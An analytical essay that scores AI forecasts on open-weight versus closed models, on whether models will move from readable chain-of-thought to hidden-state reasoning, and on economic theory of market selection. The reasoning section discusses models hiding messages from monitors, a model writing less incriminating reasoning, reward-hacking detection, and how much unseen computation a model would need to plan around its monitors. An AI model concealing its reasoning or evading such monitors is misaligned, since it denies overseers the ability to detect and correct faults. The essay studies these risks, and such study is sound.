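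In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to similar figures from another index and extended it to the date when the lag would reach zero. Raschka later measured a lag of 93 days on that same date. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

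Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain why copying can get faster without open models overtaking closed ones. A closed laboratory makes an advance, such as training models to reason at length, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and copy it. Across the three eras they studied, the time open models took to match an era's first closed model fell by about half from one era to the next. But by the time they caught up, the closed laboratories had usually released something better. Sernau was therefore right about how fast ideas spread but has so far been wrong about the result, since open models have not overtaken closed ones.

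The lag also varies by task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking than Epoch's overall average. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a hacking lag of four to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the open model Kimi K3 ranked first in a test of building web pages. But when models had to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

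The open models that came closest to the leaders are large. Meta's Muse Spark Open, described in *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), has 816 billion parameters, about forty times Sernau's limit. Small models are widely used as parts of larger systems, but open developers caught up mainly by building large models.

### Many of the tokens, little of the money

Open models do much better if we count how much text they process rather than how much customers pay for it. Some of the best data come from OpenRouter and Vercel, which let software developers send requests to many companies' models. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, and MIT Sloan summarizes their figures. Tunguz gives a later figure for open models' share on OpenRouter in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. The Vercel figures come from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight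 Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

Two other sources cover businesses. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports data from the software company Databricks. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes in detail a survey of 400 American executives commissioned by the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

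| Where | When | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| OpenRouter | mid-2026 | 69% | not reported |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Businesses (Menlo) | September 2026 | 19% | about 4% (calculated) |
| Businesses (Databricks) | November 2026 | 31% | not reported |

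The calculated figure uses Menlo's average prices, which are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones:

open share of spending = (0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

None of these sources covers the whole market. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on running models, and Nagle points out that it attracts people willing to switch. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Spending also understates how useful open models are, because a company that runs one on its own computers pays no developer for the tokens.

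The sources differ even more on how fast open models are gaining share. In Menlo's data, the odds of a token coming from an open model rose 1.9-fold in a year. At that rate, open models would reach half of all tokens in a little over two years. In Databricks' data, the odds rose 5.7-fold in four months, and at that rate open models would reach half in under two months.

Customers pay five times as much per token for a model that is a few months ahead, which can make sense when failures are expensive. Suppose a programming agent uses a million tokens on a task, and each failure wastes $50 of a programmer's time. At Menlo's prices, the closed model costs 57 cents more, so it is worth buying if it fails just 1.2 percentage points less often. If the task is instead sorting an email, which takes 1,000 tokens, and a mistake costs one cent, the closed model has to fail about 6 points less often.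 This fits the finding in *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, that closed models tended to get the valuable tasks and open ones the high-volume, cheaper tasks. The study also found that a price 10% lower went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, but this compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one company cut its prices.

Sernau's reasoning works much better for the price of a fixed level of ability. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase Mozilla recorded for an open model.

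But customers bought better models and used them far more, rather than just buying GPT-4's abilities for less. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $122.7 billion on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026, and that the three companies' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion. Patience argues that open models limit what closed developers can charge even without winning much of the market. That is plausible, but by Menlo's figures businesses still spent about seven times as much on the three leading closed developers as they had a year earlier.

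### Who pays for free models?

Neither writer anticipated that Chinese companies would supply most of the leading open models. Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" of the open boom, because everyone was building on its model. By September 2026, Meta's Llama had 7% of American businesses' spending on open models, while Chinese models had 89%, including 61% for Moonshot's Kimi.

These companies have reasons to publish weights that don't depend on selling access. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also rents customers the computers to run them on. Many American firms would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company, but they can run a Chinese model on American servers. China's government has also encouraged open releases, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. A developer a few months behind the leader can't charge the same premium, so it loses less revenue by giving its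 model away. Barnett's argument about fixed costs still applies, since someone has to pay for the training, but the money can come from another business or from investors with other aims.

Both also underestimated distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Sernau noted that the developers of Vicuna, an early open model, had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, and he took this as evidence that open developers could catch up cheaply. Distillation also made them partly dependent on the closed models they were supposed to replace. Developers can get close to a leading model by training on its answers, but they need something else to surpass it.

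The third omission was the size of the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used in training show how large these gains were. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
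| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with about 120 times less computation, and it far outscored GPT-4 with a fifth as much.

Closed developers benefited too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, less than five times GPT-4's total. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes post-training, though a commenter there points out that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models may have used more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's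 article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones.

Cheaper training should help Sernau's side, since more developers can afford it. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which many companies could afford. But that figure is for one model, and a developer must also pay for the research needed to decide what to train. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements also work better at large scale. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000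 times larger. Researchers with little computing power might discard such an idea because it hardly helps them.

### Verdict

| Measure | Sernau: open models will win | Barnett: only a few firms will matter |
|---|---|---|
| Best available model | Wrong so far, by three to five months on most measures | No clear prediction |
| Share of tokens | Right on OpenRouter and Vercel, not yet among businesses | Wrong on those services, if this is what "market share" means |
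| Share of spending | Wrong | Mostly right |
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Right that it would fall | No prediction |

Sernau's memo was about which models would be better and what people would pay for, so he can't defend it by citing tokens. He was wrong about the direction of both. But he said people would stop paying only once open models were comparable in quality, and his defenders could reply that open models haven't yet reached that point for the most valuable work. "Market share" could mean use or sales, but Barnett must mean sales, because his argument is about recovering fixed costs.

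His hundredfold threshold has had only one rough test. DeepSeek was about a hundredfold behind Grok 4 in computation. It received 15% of American businesses' spending on open models, or about 0.6% of all spending on models if open models get 4%. That is close to "effectively zero", yet in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter. The threshold also can't be used to identify the winner, since Anthropic earned far more than xAI, the maker of Grok, while training most of its models with less computation than Grok 4.

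Neither writer gave a date. In 2023 the best models were already closed and came from a few companies, so someone who assumed this would continue would have predicted the leaders and the revenue about as well as Barnett did, but would have missed the rise in open models' share of tokens.

Competition explains more here than it did for humanlike manners or cheating. A laboratory without rivals would have had little reason to publish the weights of its best models, while companies that were behind used free models to win users from the leaders. Competition is only one cause of the fall in prices, because better algorithms and chips would have made models cheaper to run anyway.

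Open models have spread most where developers can switch easily and the work is cheap and plentiful. They are also valuable where closed models can't be used, such as on the phones that East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. But the kind of tinkering that impressed Sernau is still uncommon. Only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's report did any post-training in 2026, and 90% of those relied on outside partners. Cursor, one of the exceptions, built on a Chinese open model with help from a hosting company.

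## Reasoning in readable text or in hidden states

The best models of 2026, open and closed, work through hard problems in text before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and they can read it to see how a model reached its answer. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, predicts that a company under competitive pressure will move away from readable reasoning around March 2027. That date is still ahead, so any verdict on the prediction is provisional.

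In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is racing Chinese and American rivals. In March 2027, with thousands of copies of its AI working as researchers, OpenBrain supplements its model's written reasoning with "a higher-bandwidth thought process (neuralese recurrence and memory)". Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in long lists of numbers instead of words. OpenBrain's researchers must then ask the model to translate its thoughts or try to decipher them with limited tools.

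In a technical note accompanying the story, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into its best models by April 2025. They guessed that the gain was too small to justify less efficient training. They forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027, because developers would have better techniques and would spend a larger share of training on post-training. This argument assumes that developers select methods by how much ability they get for their training budget, so it doesn't require customers to want hidden reasoning.

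*AI 2027* forecasts neuralese but also describes alternatives. Models might reason in an artificial language that people can't follow, or developers might train the written reasoning to look nice, and models might learn to hide messages from monitors. It is also possible, according to *AI 2027*, that the first AIs to automate AI research will still think in mostly honest English. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes the opposite forecast for the same year, that language models will still reason in text. This is also the baseline forecast, since the leading models reasoned in text in 2025.

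### Seventeen bits against 128,000

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every layer changes the list. At the top, the model uses the final list to choose the next token, which then enters at the bottom. Each layer can also use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but only at that same layer. A conclusion reached in the top layers can therefore reach the bottom layers only as a written token.

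The number of layers in a model limits how long it can think without writing. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of work in sequence before it has to produce a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can do up to 100,000 layers of work in sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concludes that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text.

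A written token is also a narrow channel. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

while a hidden state of 8,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for

8,000 × 16 = 128,000 bits

or about 7,700 times as much. *AI 2027* makes the same comparison and puts the possible gain at over 1,000 times.

However, a hidden state with room for more information does not necessarily hold more useful information. Its numbers may repeat each other or contain mostly noise, and the model has to learn to put something there that its lower layers can use. If the next step of a sum needs only the digit 7, a token is enough. The comparison also leaves out the information that later steps look up from earlier ones, which is far more than 17 bits per token. Hidden states should help most when writing a word would force the model to discard something, such as several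 routes that it has not yet ruled out.

### Why developers have kept to text

Training is much faster with text than with neuralese. When a model learns from the sentence "This is an example", the whole sentence is available in advance, so the model can practise predicting every word at once. With neuralese, the input to each step is a hidden state that doesn't exist until the previous step is finished. A passage of 1,000 tokens then takes 1,000 steps, one after another, which wastes chips designed to do many calculations at the same time.

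The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway. This helps explain why the forecast depends on post-training taking a larger share of training. Grok 4's training already moved in that direction in 2025.

People have also written millions of worked solutions that a model can imitate, and nobody has written any in hidden states.

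Readable reasoning also helps developers find faults. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI uses it to detect reward hacking. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that checking a model's reasoning can be far more effective than checking only its actions and answers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that readable reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI now monitors all customers' use of its Astra model with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant computing power. A company that commits this much computing power to monitoring has its own incentive to keep the reasoning readable.

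Customers give a developer much less reason to keep its models' reasoning in readable text. Raschka points out in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1. If the reasoning stopped being text, users would notice only better or cheaper answers, so readable reasoning is another trait that buyers can't easily reward, even if safety helps sell models.

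Better tools for translating hidden states into text could reduce the drawbacks of hidden reasoning for developers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states represented its situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than accurate description, so a description can still be misleading. Such a tool also helps monitor models that reason in text, but if it became reliable, developers would give up less by switching to neuralese.

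### Passing hidden states between tokens

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta tested the idea in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. They began training with written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with hidden ones. *AI 2027* uses a figure from their paper to explain neuralese.

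Coconut did best on logic puzzles that required searching through a web of statements of the form "every A is a B". It solved 97% of them, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, and generated about 14 tokens per puzzle instead of 49. A hidden state could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model didn't have to commit to one early. But it solved only 34% of school mathematics problems, compared with 43% for written reasoning, although it used about a third as many tokens. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

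Later methods still depend on text. CODI, from 2025, trains a model that reasons in hidden states to match a teacher that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined both methods, but on models of at most 4 billion parameters. Soft Thinking, a compromise that *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses for comparison, feeds back a weighted mixture of possible next tokens. A model that gives "left" a 60% probability and "right" 40% can therefore carry both options into the next step.

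The design closest to the scenario's is the Full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which Raschka describes. It combines each written token with the hidden state that produced it and passes both to the next step. In a billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. But the reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, which every commercial chatbot has to do.

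These results support the claim that hidden states can save tokens and help with search. They don't yet show that the savings persist in a large general model, or that they would make up for slower training.

### Looping avoids the main cost

A looped transformer is an easier way to do more computation in hidden states. It sends each token through the same layers several times before choosing the next one. Nanbeige4.2, an open-weight model, has 22 layers and uses them twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with about half as many layer weights. The loop ends when the model writes a token, and the final hidden state isn't fed back into the first layer for the next token, so developers can still train on every token of a passage in parallel.

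The table combines figures from Raschka and from *How concerned should we be about Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author relied partly on an AI summary of the research.

| Looped model | Parameters | Passes through the repeated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | up to 64 |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2 (July 2026) | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie (July 2026) | 20 billion | 2 |
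| SMELT (September 2026) | up to 54 billion, not counting embeddings | 2 |

The largest models use the fewest passes. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved results slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation and less stable training. The benefit of extra passes also depends on the task. Huginn stopped improving after about eight passes on a test of common sense, but kept improving beyond that on mathematics and programming.

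Looping doesn't save arithmetic compared with an equally deep ordinary model, because the computer still has to calculate every pass. SMELT made a fairer comparison between looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. That saving is large enough to interest a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but far smaller than the thousandfold advantage that the bit comparison might suggest.

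### Had a leading model made the switch?

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but made less of its thinking visible. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises an anonymous source's account that the technique was looping. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping in only part of the model.

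Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but neither confirmed nor denied the looping. Raschka thinks looping is very likely, but notes that a model with a larger number of ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, but the card's account of Astra's training doesn't describe the architecture.

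Even if the report is right, Astra is not what Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted, because it can do somewhat more computation between tokens but still has to write down any long chain of reasoning. By December 2026 no leading model was known to carry its reasoning from token to token in hidden states. But closed developers publish little about their designs, and in their scenario OpenBrain keeps its neuralese model in-house, so outsiders might not learn of a real one for some time.

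Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. The company found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models rather than to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

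In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki, Korbak and other OpenAI researchers (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models improve, so a developer could lose much of the benefit of readable reasoning without adopting neuralese.

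### What developers have promised

The 2025 position paper called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that it had asked developers to report changes like the one reported in Astra. OpenAI still describes preserving the ability to monitor reasoning as a core goal of its research. It has also said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that OpenAI didn't say where the limit was.

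Such promises are weak evidence about what a company will do if a rival gains a large advantage from hidden reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Looping makes that easier, because the number of passes can be easy to change. Huginn's developers mostly trained it with 32 passes or fewer and could then run it with 64. *How concerned should we be about Astra* raises the possibility that OpenAI could increase Astra's passes in the same way, though nobody outside the company knows whether Astra's training would allow this. Larger research models use few passes, which suggests that adding more might not be worthwhile.

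### Interim verdict

The predicted shift to reasoning in hidden states had not happened by December 2026. Leading models still did their long reasoning in text, in line with the baseline forecast, and the reported looping in Astra was at most a small step away from that. The broader concern in *AI 2027*, that developers would find it harder to follow their models' reasoning, was proving more accurate than its specific prediction about architecture.

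The forecast's deadline is April 2027, so it is too early to score its timing. The scenario's measures for 2025 progressed at 65% of the predicted speed. If the whole scenario ran at that pace, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would become about 35, and the change would come in early 2028.

The change hasn't occurred yet, so it can't be attributed to competition, but this case could be an unusually good test of competition's influence. A laboratory without rivals would also want cheaper training, but it could easily give up a saving of 7% to 18% to keep its models' reasoning readable. If developers who say they want readable reasoning abandon it soon after a rival does, competition will be the most likely explanation. So far, only small research models pass hidden states between tokens, while looping is used in at least one small released model and probably in Astra.

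The following outcomes would settle the score at the end of April 2027:

| What the evidence shows | Score |
|---|---|
| One of a leading developer's best models carries hidden states from token to token, and does much worse on long problems without them | Hit |
| No such model, but the best ones do at least ten times as much computing in sequence between tokens as GPT-4, or reason in a language people can't follow | Partial hit |
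| The best models still do their long reasoning in text that developers can follow, with less than ten times GPT-4's depth | Miss on timing, with direction still open |

The tenfold threshold is a judgement. *How concerned should we be about Astra* doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would let a model plan a reliable way around its monitors without writing anything down, but says 10 or 20 times that depth might. An earlier proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger set a much higher threshold of 100,000 sequential operations, or about 250 passes through GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, considered Roger's threshold far too lenient.

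The developer or outside evaluators with access to the model could provide evidence that the prediction was correct. Open-weight models, which trail the leading closed models by a few months, would provide a later check, because anyone can inspect their architecture.

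## What economists know about selection among firms

Most of these predictions are based on the assumption that competition can change what a whole industry makes, but few address how fast or how accurately it does so. Economists have studied both questions in ordinary markets since the mid-twentieth century, first with theory and later with records of individual factories.

### Survival without foresight

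Textbook economics assumes that firms maximise profit, although managers often don't know which choice would do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could still make predictions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road it was could predict where the traffic would soon be. Firms need profit as these travellers need petrol, and those that lose money disappear from the market.

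Firms can survive on any positive profit, even one much lower than the highest possible. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest competitor wins even if everyone loafs. His kind of prediction is also about the industry as a whole, not what any one firm will do. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that it hasn't changed its staffing. Firms that already happened to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive, and the industry ends up using less labour.

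When markets select among firms, luck can look a lot like skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Someone who saw only those pairs might think the leaders were skilled. A company's long life is therefore poor evidence of good decisions unless we know how many similar companies started out.

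Milton Friedman went further than Alchian in a 1953 essay on method, arguing that economists could treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, whether their decisions came from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Firms that happened to act like maximisers would prosper and expand, and the others would shrink. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a review of this literature, points out that Alchian expected selection to produce only relatively better firms, while Friedman needed it to produce the best. Alchian's version can support a forecast of which way an industry will move when conditions change, whereas Friedman's is a forecast of where the industry will end up.

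### What Winter thought was missing

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 doctoral thesis by building simple models of an industry. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. He had earlier called the survival argument a "crutch" for standard theory in *Competition and Selection* (Winter, 1987). Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique is less well known than Friedman's essay.

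Market selection can work only on what firms try, a limitation Alchian had already accepted. He compared a firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. A firm that makes only small improvements to its present method can get stuck in the same way, and if its rivals all started from similar methods, they may get stuck too.

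Selection also needs behaviour that persists. If a firm sets its prices by tossing a coin each month, a lucky month gives it money to expand but makes it no more likely to choose well the next month. Random chance therefore doesn't belong on Friedman's list. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes firms as following established routines and sometimes searching for better ones. Selection can act on routines because a firm that grows keeps using the routine that made it profitable.

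But the same persistence can leave a firm with an outdated routine when conditions change. Under the growth rule for competing designs, a method that gains 10% a year on its rival and starts with 1% of the market has less than 3% after ten years. If fuel prices or customers' tastes then change in its rival's favor, the method will never have held much of the market, and an economist who correctly identified its advantage will still have been wrong to predict its success.

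Copying can spread successful practices faster than the failure of weaker firms does. Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful companies seemed to have in common, such as their usual mark-ups or advertising. Firms may copy the wrong features, but some imperfect imitators stumble on an improvement. Changing markets still make it hard to judge what works, because when sales rise after a firm changes its methods, it often can't tell whether the new methods or a better market was responsible.

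*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes several ways in which selection can favour weak firms:

- In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, weaker strategies often survived if they gained a foothold early.
- Barnett found that large organisations could survive while being feeble competitors, because their size protected them.
- Denrell, Liu and Le Mens showed that if luck lasts from one year to the next and extreme results are common, the top performers are increasingly the luckiest, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

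Even a market that selects for profit needn't become efficient. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. They proved that a firm which maximises profit, and consistently gets a higher return than a rival whose owner is equally patient, eventually drives that rival out. But as some firms grow and others shrink, output and prices change, so a technology that is most profitable when rare may become less profitable once it is common. If prices respond strongly enough to output, the firms' shares can cycle forever without the industry settling on the efficient mix.

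### Do markets reward accurate forecasts?

The theory is most exact for traders, because the accuracy of a trader's beliefs has a precise mathematical definition. Its conclusions depend on whether the market is complete, meaning that people can trade in advance on every possible outcome. In a complete market, a farmer could buy a contract that pays $1 if it rains on a particular day.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that in a complete market with equally patient traders, those who forecast accurately eventually drive out those who don't, regardless of their appetite for risk. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result for complete markets and showed that it can fail in incomplete ones.

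A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how the first result works. Ann knows the true odds, while Bob thinks the coin is fair. They start with $100 each. Before every toss, each of them divides all their money between heads and tails according to their beliefs, so Ann puts 60% on heads and Bob puts 50%. Whoever has money on the winning side shares the pot in proportion to their stakes. The ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's then changes by:

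0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 after heads, and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 after tails

After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the ratio is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, so Ann has $176 of the $200. If they kept playing, her share would approach 100%.

Selection works much more slowly against small errors. If Bob had put the chance of heads at 55%, Ann would have only 1.7 times as much money as him after the same 100 tosses. The slightly greedy machines in Ely and Szentes's model benefited from similarly weak selection. Patience can also matter more than accuracy. Suppose Bob again thinks the coin is fair, but Ann spends 3% of her money after every toss and Bob spends nothing. After 100 tosses, Bob has almost three times as much as Ann, despite his worse forecasts.

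Without the betting market, Ann and Bob can invest only in the same fund, which returns 5% a year. Ann expects 5% and keeps 95% of her wealth invested each year. Bob mistakenly expects 10%, so he spends less now and keeps 98% invested. As a result, his wealth grows about 3% a year faster than Ann's and doubles relative to hers every 22 years. Bob's mistake makes him richer, though he may regret spending so little. In a complete market, Ann could have taken his money by betting against his forecast.

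Firms operate in incomplete markets. Nobody sells a contract that pays out if a new way of organising a warehouse works, and outsiders usually can't bet against a private company they think is badly run. Blume and Easley show that investors with mistaken beliefs can therefore grow richer and keep poorly run firms in business by continuing to fund them. When markets are complete and every investor has accurate expectations, poorly run firms never open, so the outcome is efficient without selection.

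### How different are factories in the same industry?

Producers in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which would not happen if competition quickly removed the inefficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 1.9 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow 2009) makes the same comparison in those two countries and finds gaps of more than five to one.

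The productivity gaps also last. In the studies Syverson reviews, producers typically keep 60% to 80% of their advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. A plant that is 20% more productive than average one year would typically be 12% to 16% more productive than average the next. Random errors in a single year's figures can't explain that pattern, but lasting errors might, such as when two bakeries report the same number of workers but one has far more experienced staff.

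Another problem is that researchers usually measure a plant's output by its sales, so a plant that charges more looks more efficient. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this by studying 11 products that vary little in quality, including concrete, white bread and cardboard boxes. American census records included the quantities that plants sold as well as their revenue, so the researchers could calculate how many units each plant made from its inputs.

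Physically efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, with a correlation of about −0.5. New plants were slightly more efficient than established ones but also charged less, so sales figures understated their efficiency. Efficient plants were less likely to close, but demand, meaning how much customers would buy from a plant at a given price, had more influence on which plants survived.

Suppose two bakeries each spend $100 on inputs. The first makes 110 loaves and sells them for $1 each, earning $10. The second makes 100 loaves but can charge $1.15 each because it is closer to the shops, so it earns $15. Competition favours the second bakery, although the first is better at making bread. This is what Foster and colleagues mean by selection on profitability. Technical efficiency helps a firm survive by raising its profit, but so do a good location and loyal customers. Someone who forecasts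 an industry's future by comparing only how well its technologies work will miss these other advantages.

### Does competition improve management?

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) studied management practices, one likely cause of the gaps between firms. Their team interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored 18 practices, such as how firms tracked production, set targets and chose whom to promote. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

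Those comparisons can't rule out other explanations, since a well-run firm may itself change how much competition there is. English hospitals allowed a better test because governments avoid closing hospitals where they fear losing a close election, so some areas have more hospitals for reasons that have little to do with management. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, used this difference to estimate that one additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and increased survival among heart-attack patients. English public hospitals don't normally go bankrupt, so competition must have worked mainly by making existing managers do better.

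Schmitz (2005) studied the American and Canadian iron ore industries, where productivity had hardly changed for years when Brazilian ore began to compete for their customers in the early 1980s. Productivity then doubled within a few years. Some mines closed, but most of the improvement came from mines that stayed open and changed their work practices. Competition can therefore change an industry much faster than the failure of firms alone would.

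Selection among firms can also leave obvious improvements unused for decades. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues arranged free consulting for randomly chosen plants owned by large textile firms near Mumbai. The consultants introduced practices that were standard in other countries, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with similar plants that got little help.

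Rivals didn't copy the more profitable management practices, despite the 17% improvement, because some owners hadn't heard of them and others doubted that they would pay. Tariffs limited competition from abroad. The better-run firms didn't expand and take over the market either, because owners trusted few people outside the family to manage a new plant. A firm's growth therefore depended partly on how many male relatives were available.

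### Keyboards and lock-in

Lock-in can keep out a better design even when everyone knows about it. The standard example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriters tended to jam, and their makers arrived at QWERTY while trying to prevent this. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented another layout in 1936, but QWERTY remained the standard. David cites wartime US Navy experiments in which the gain from switching to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

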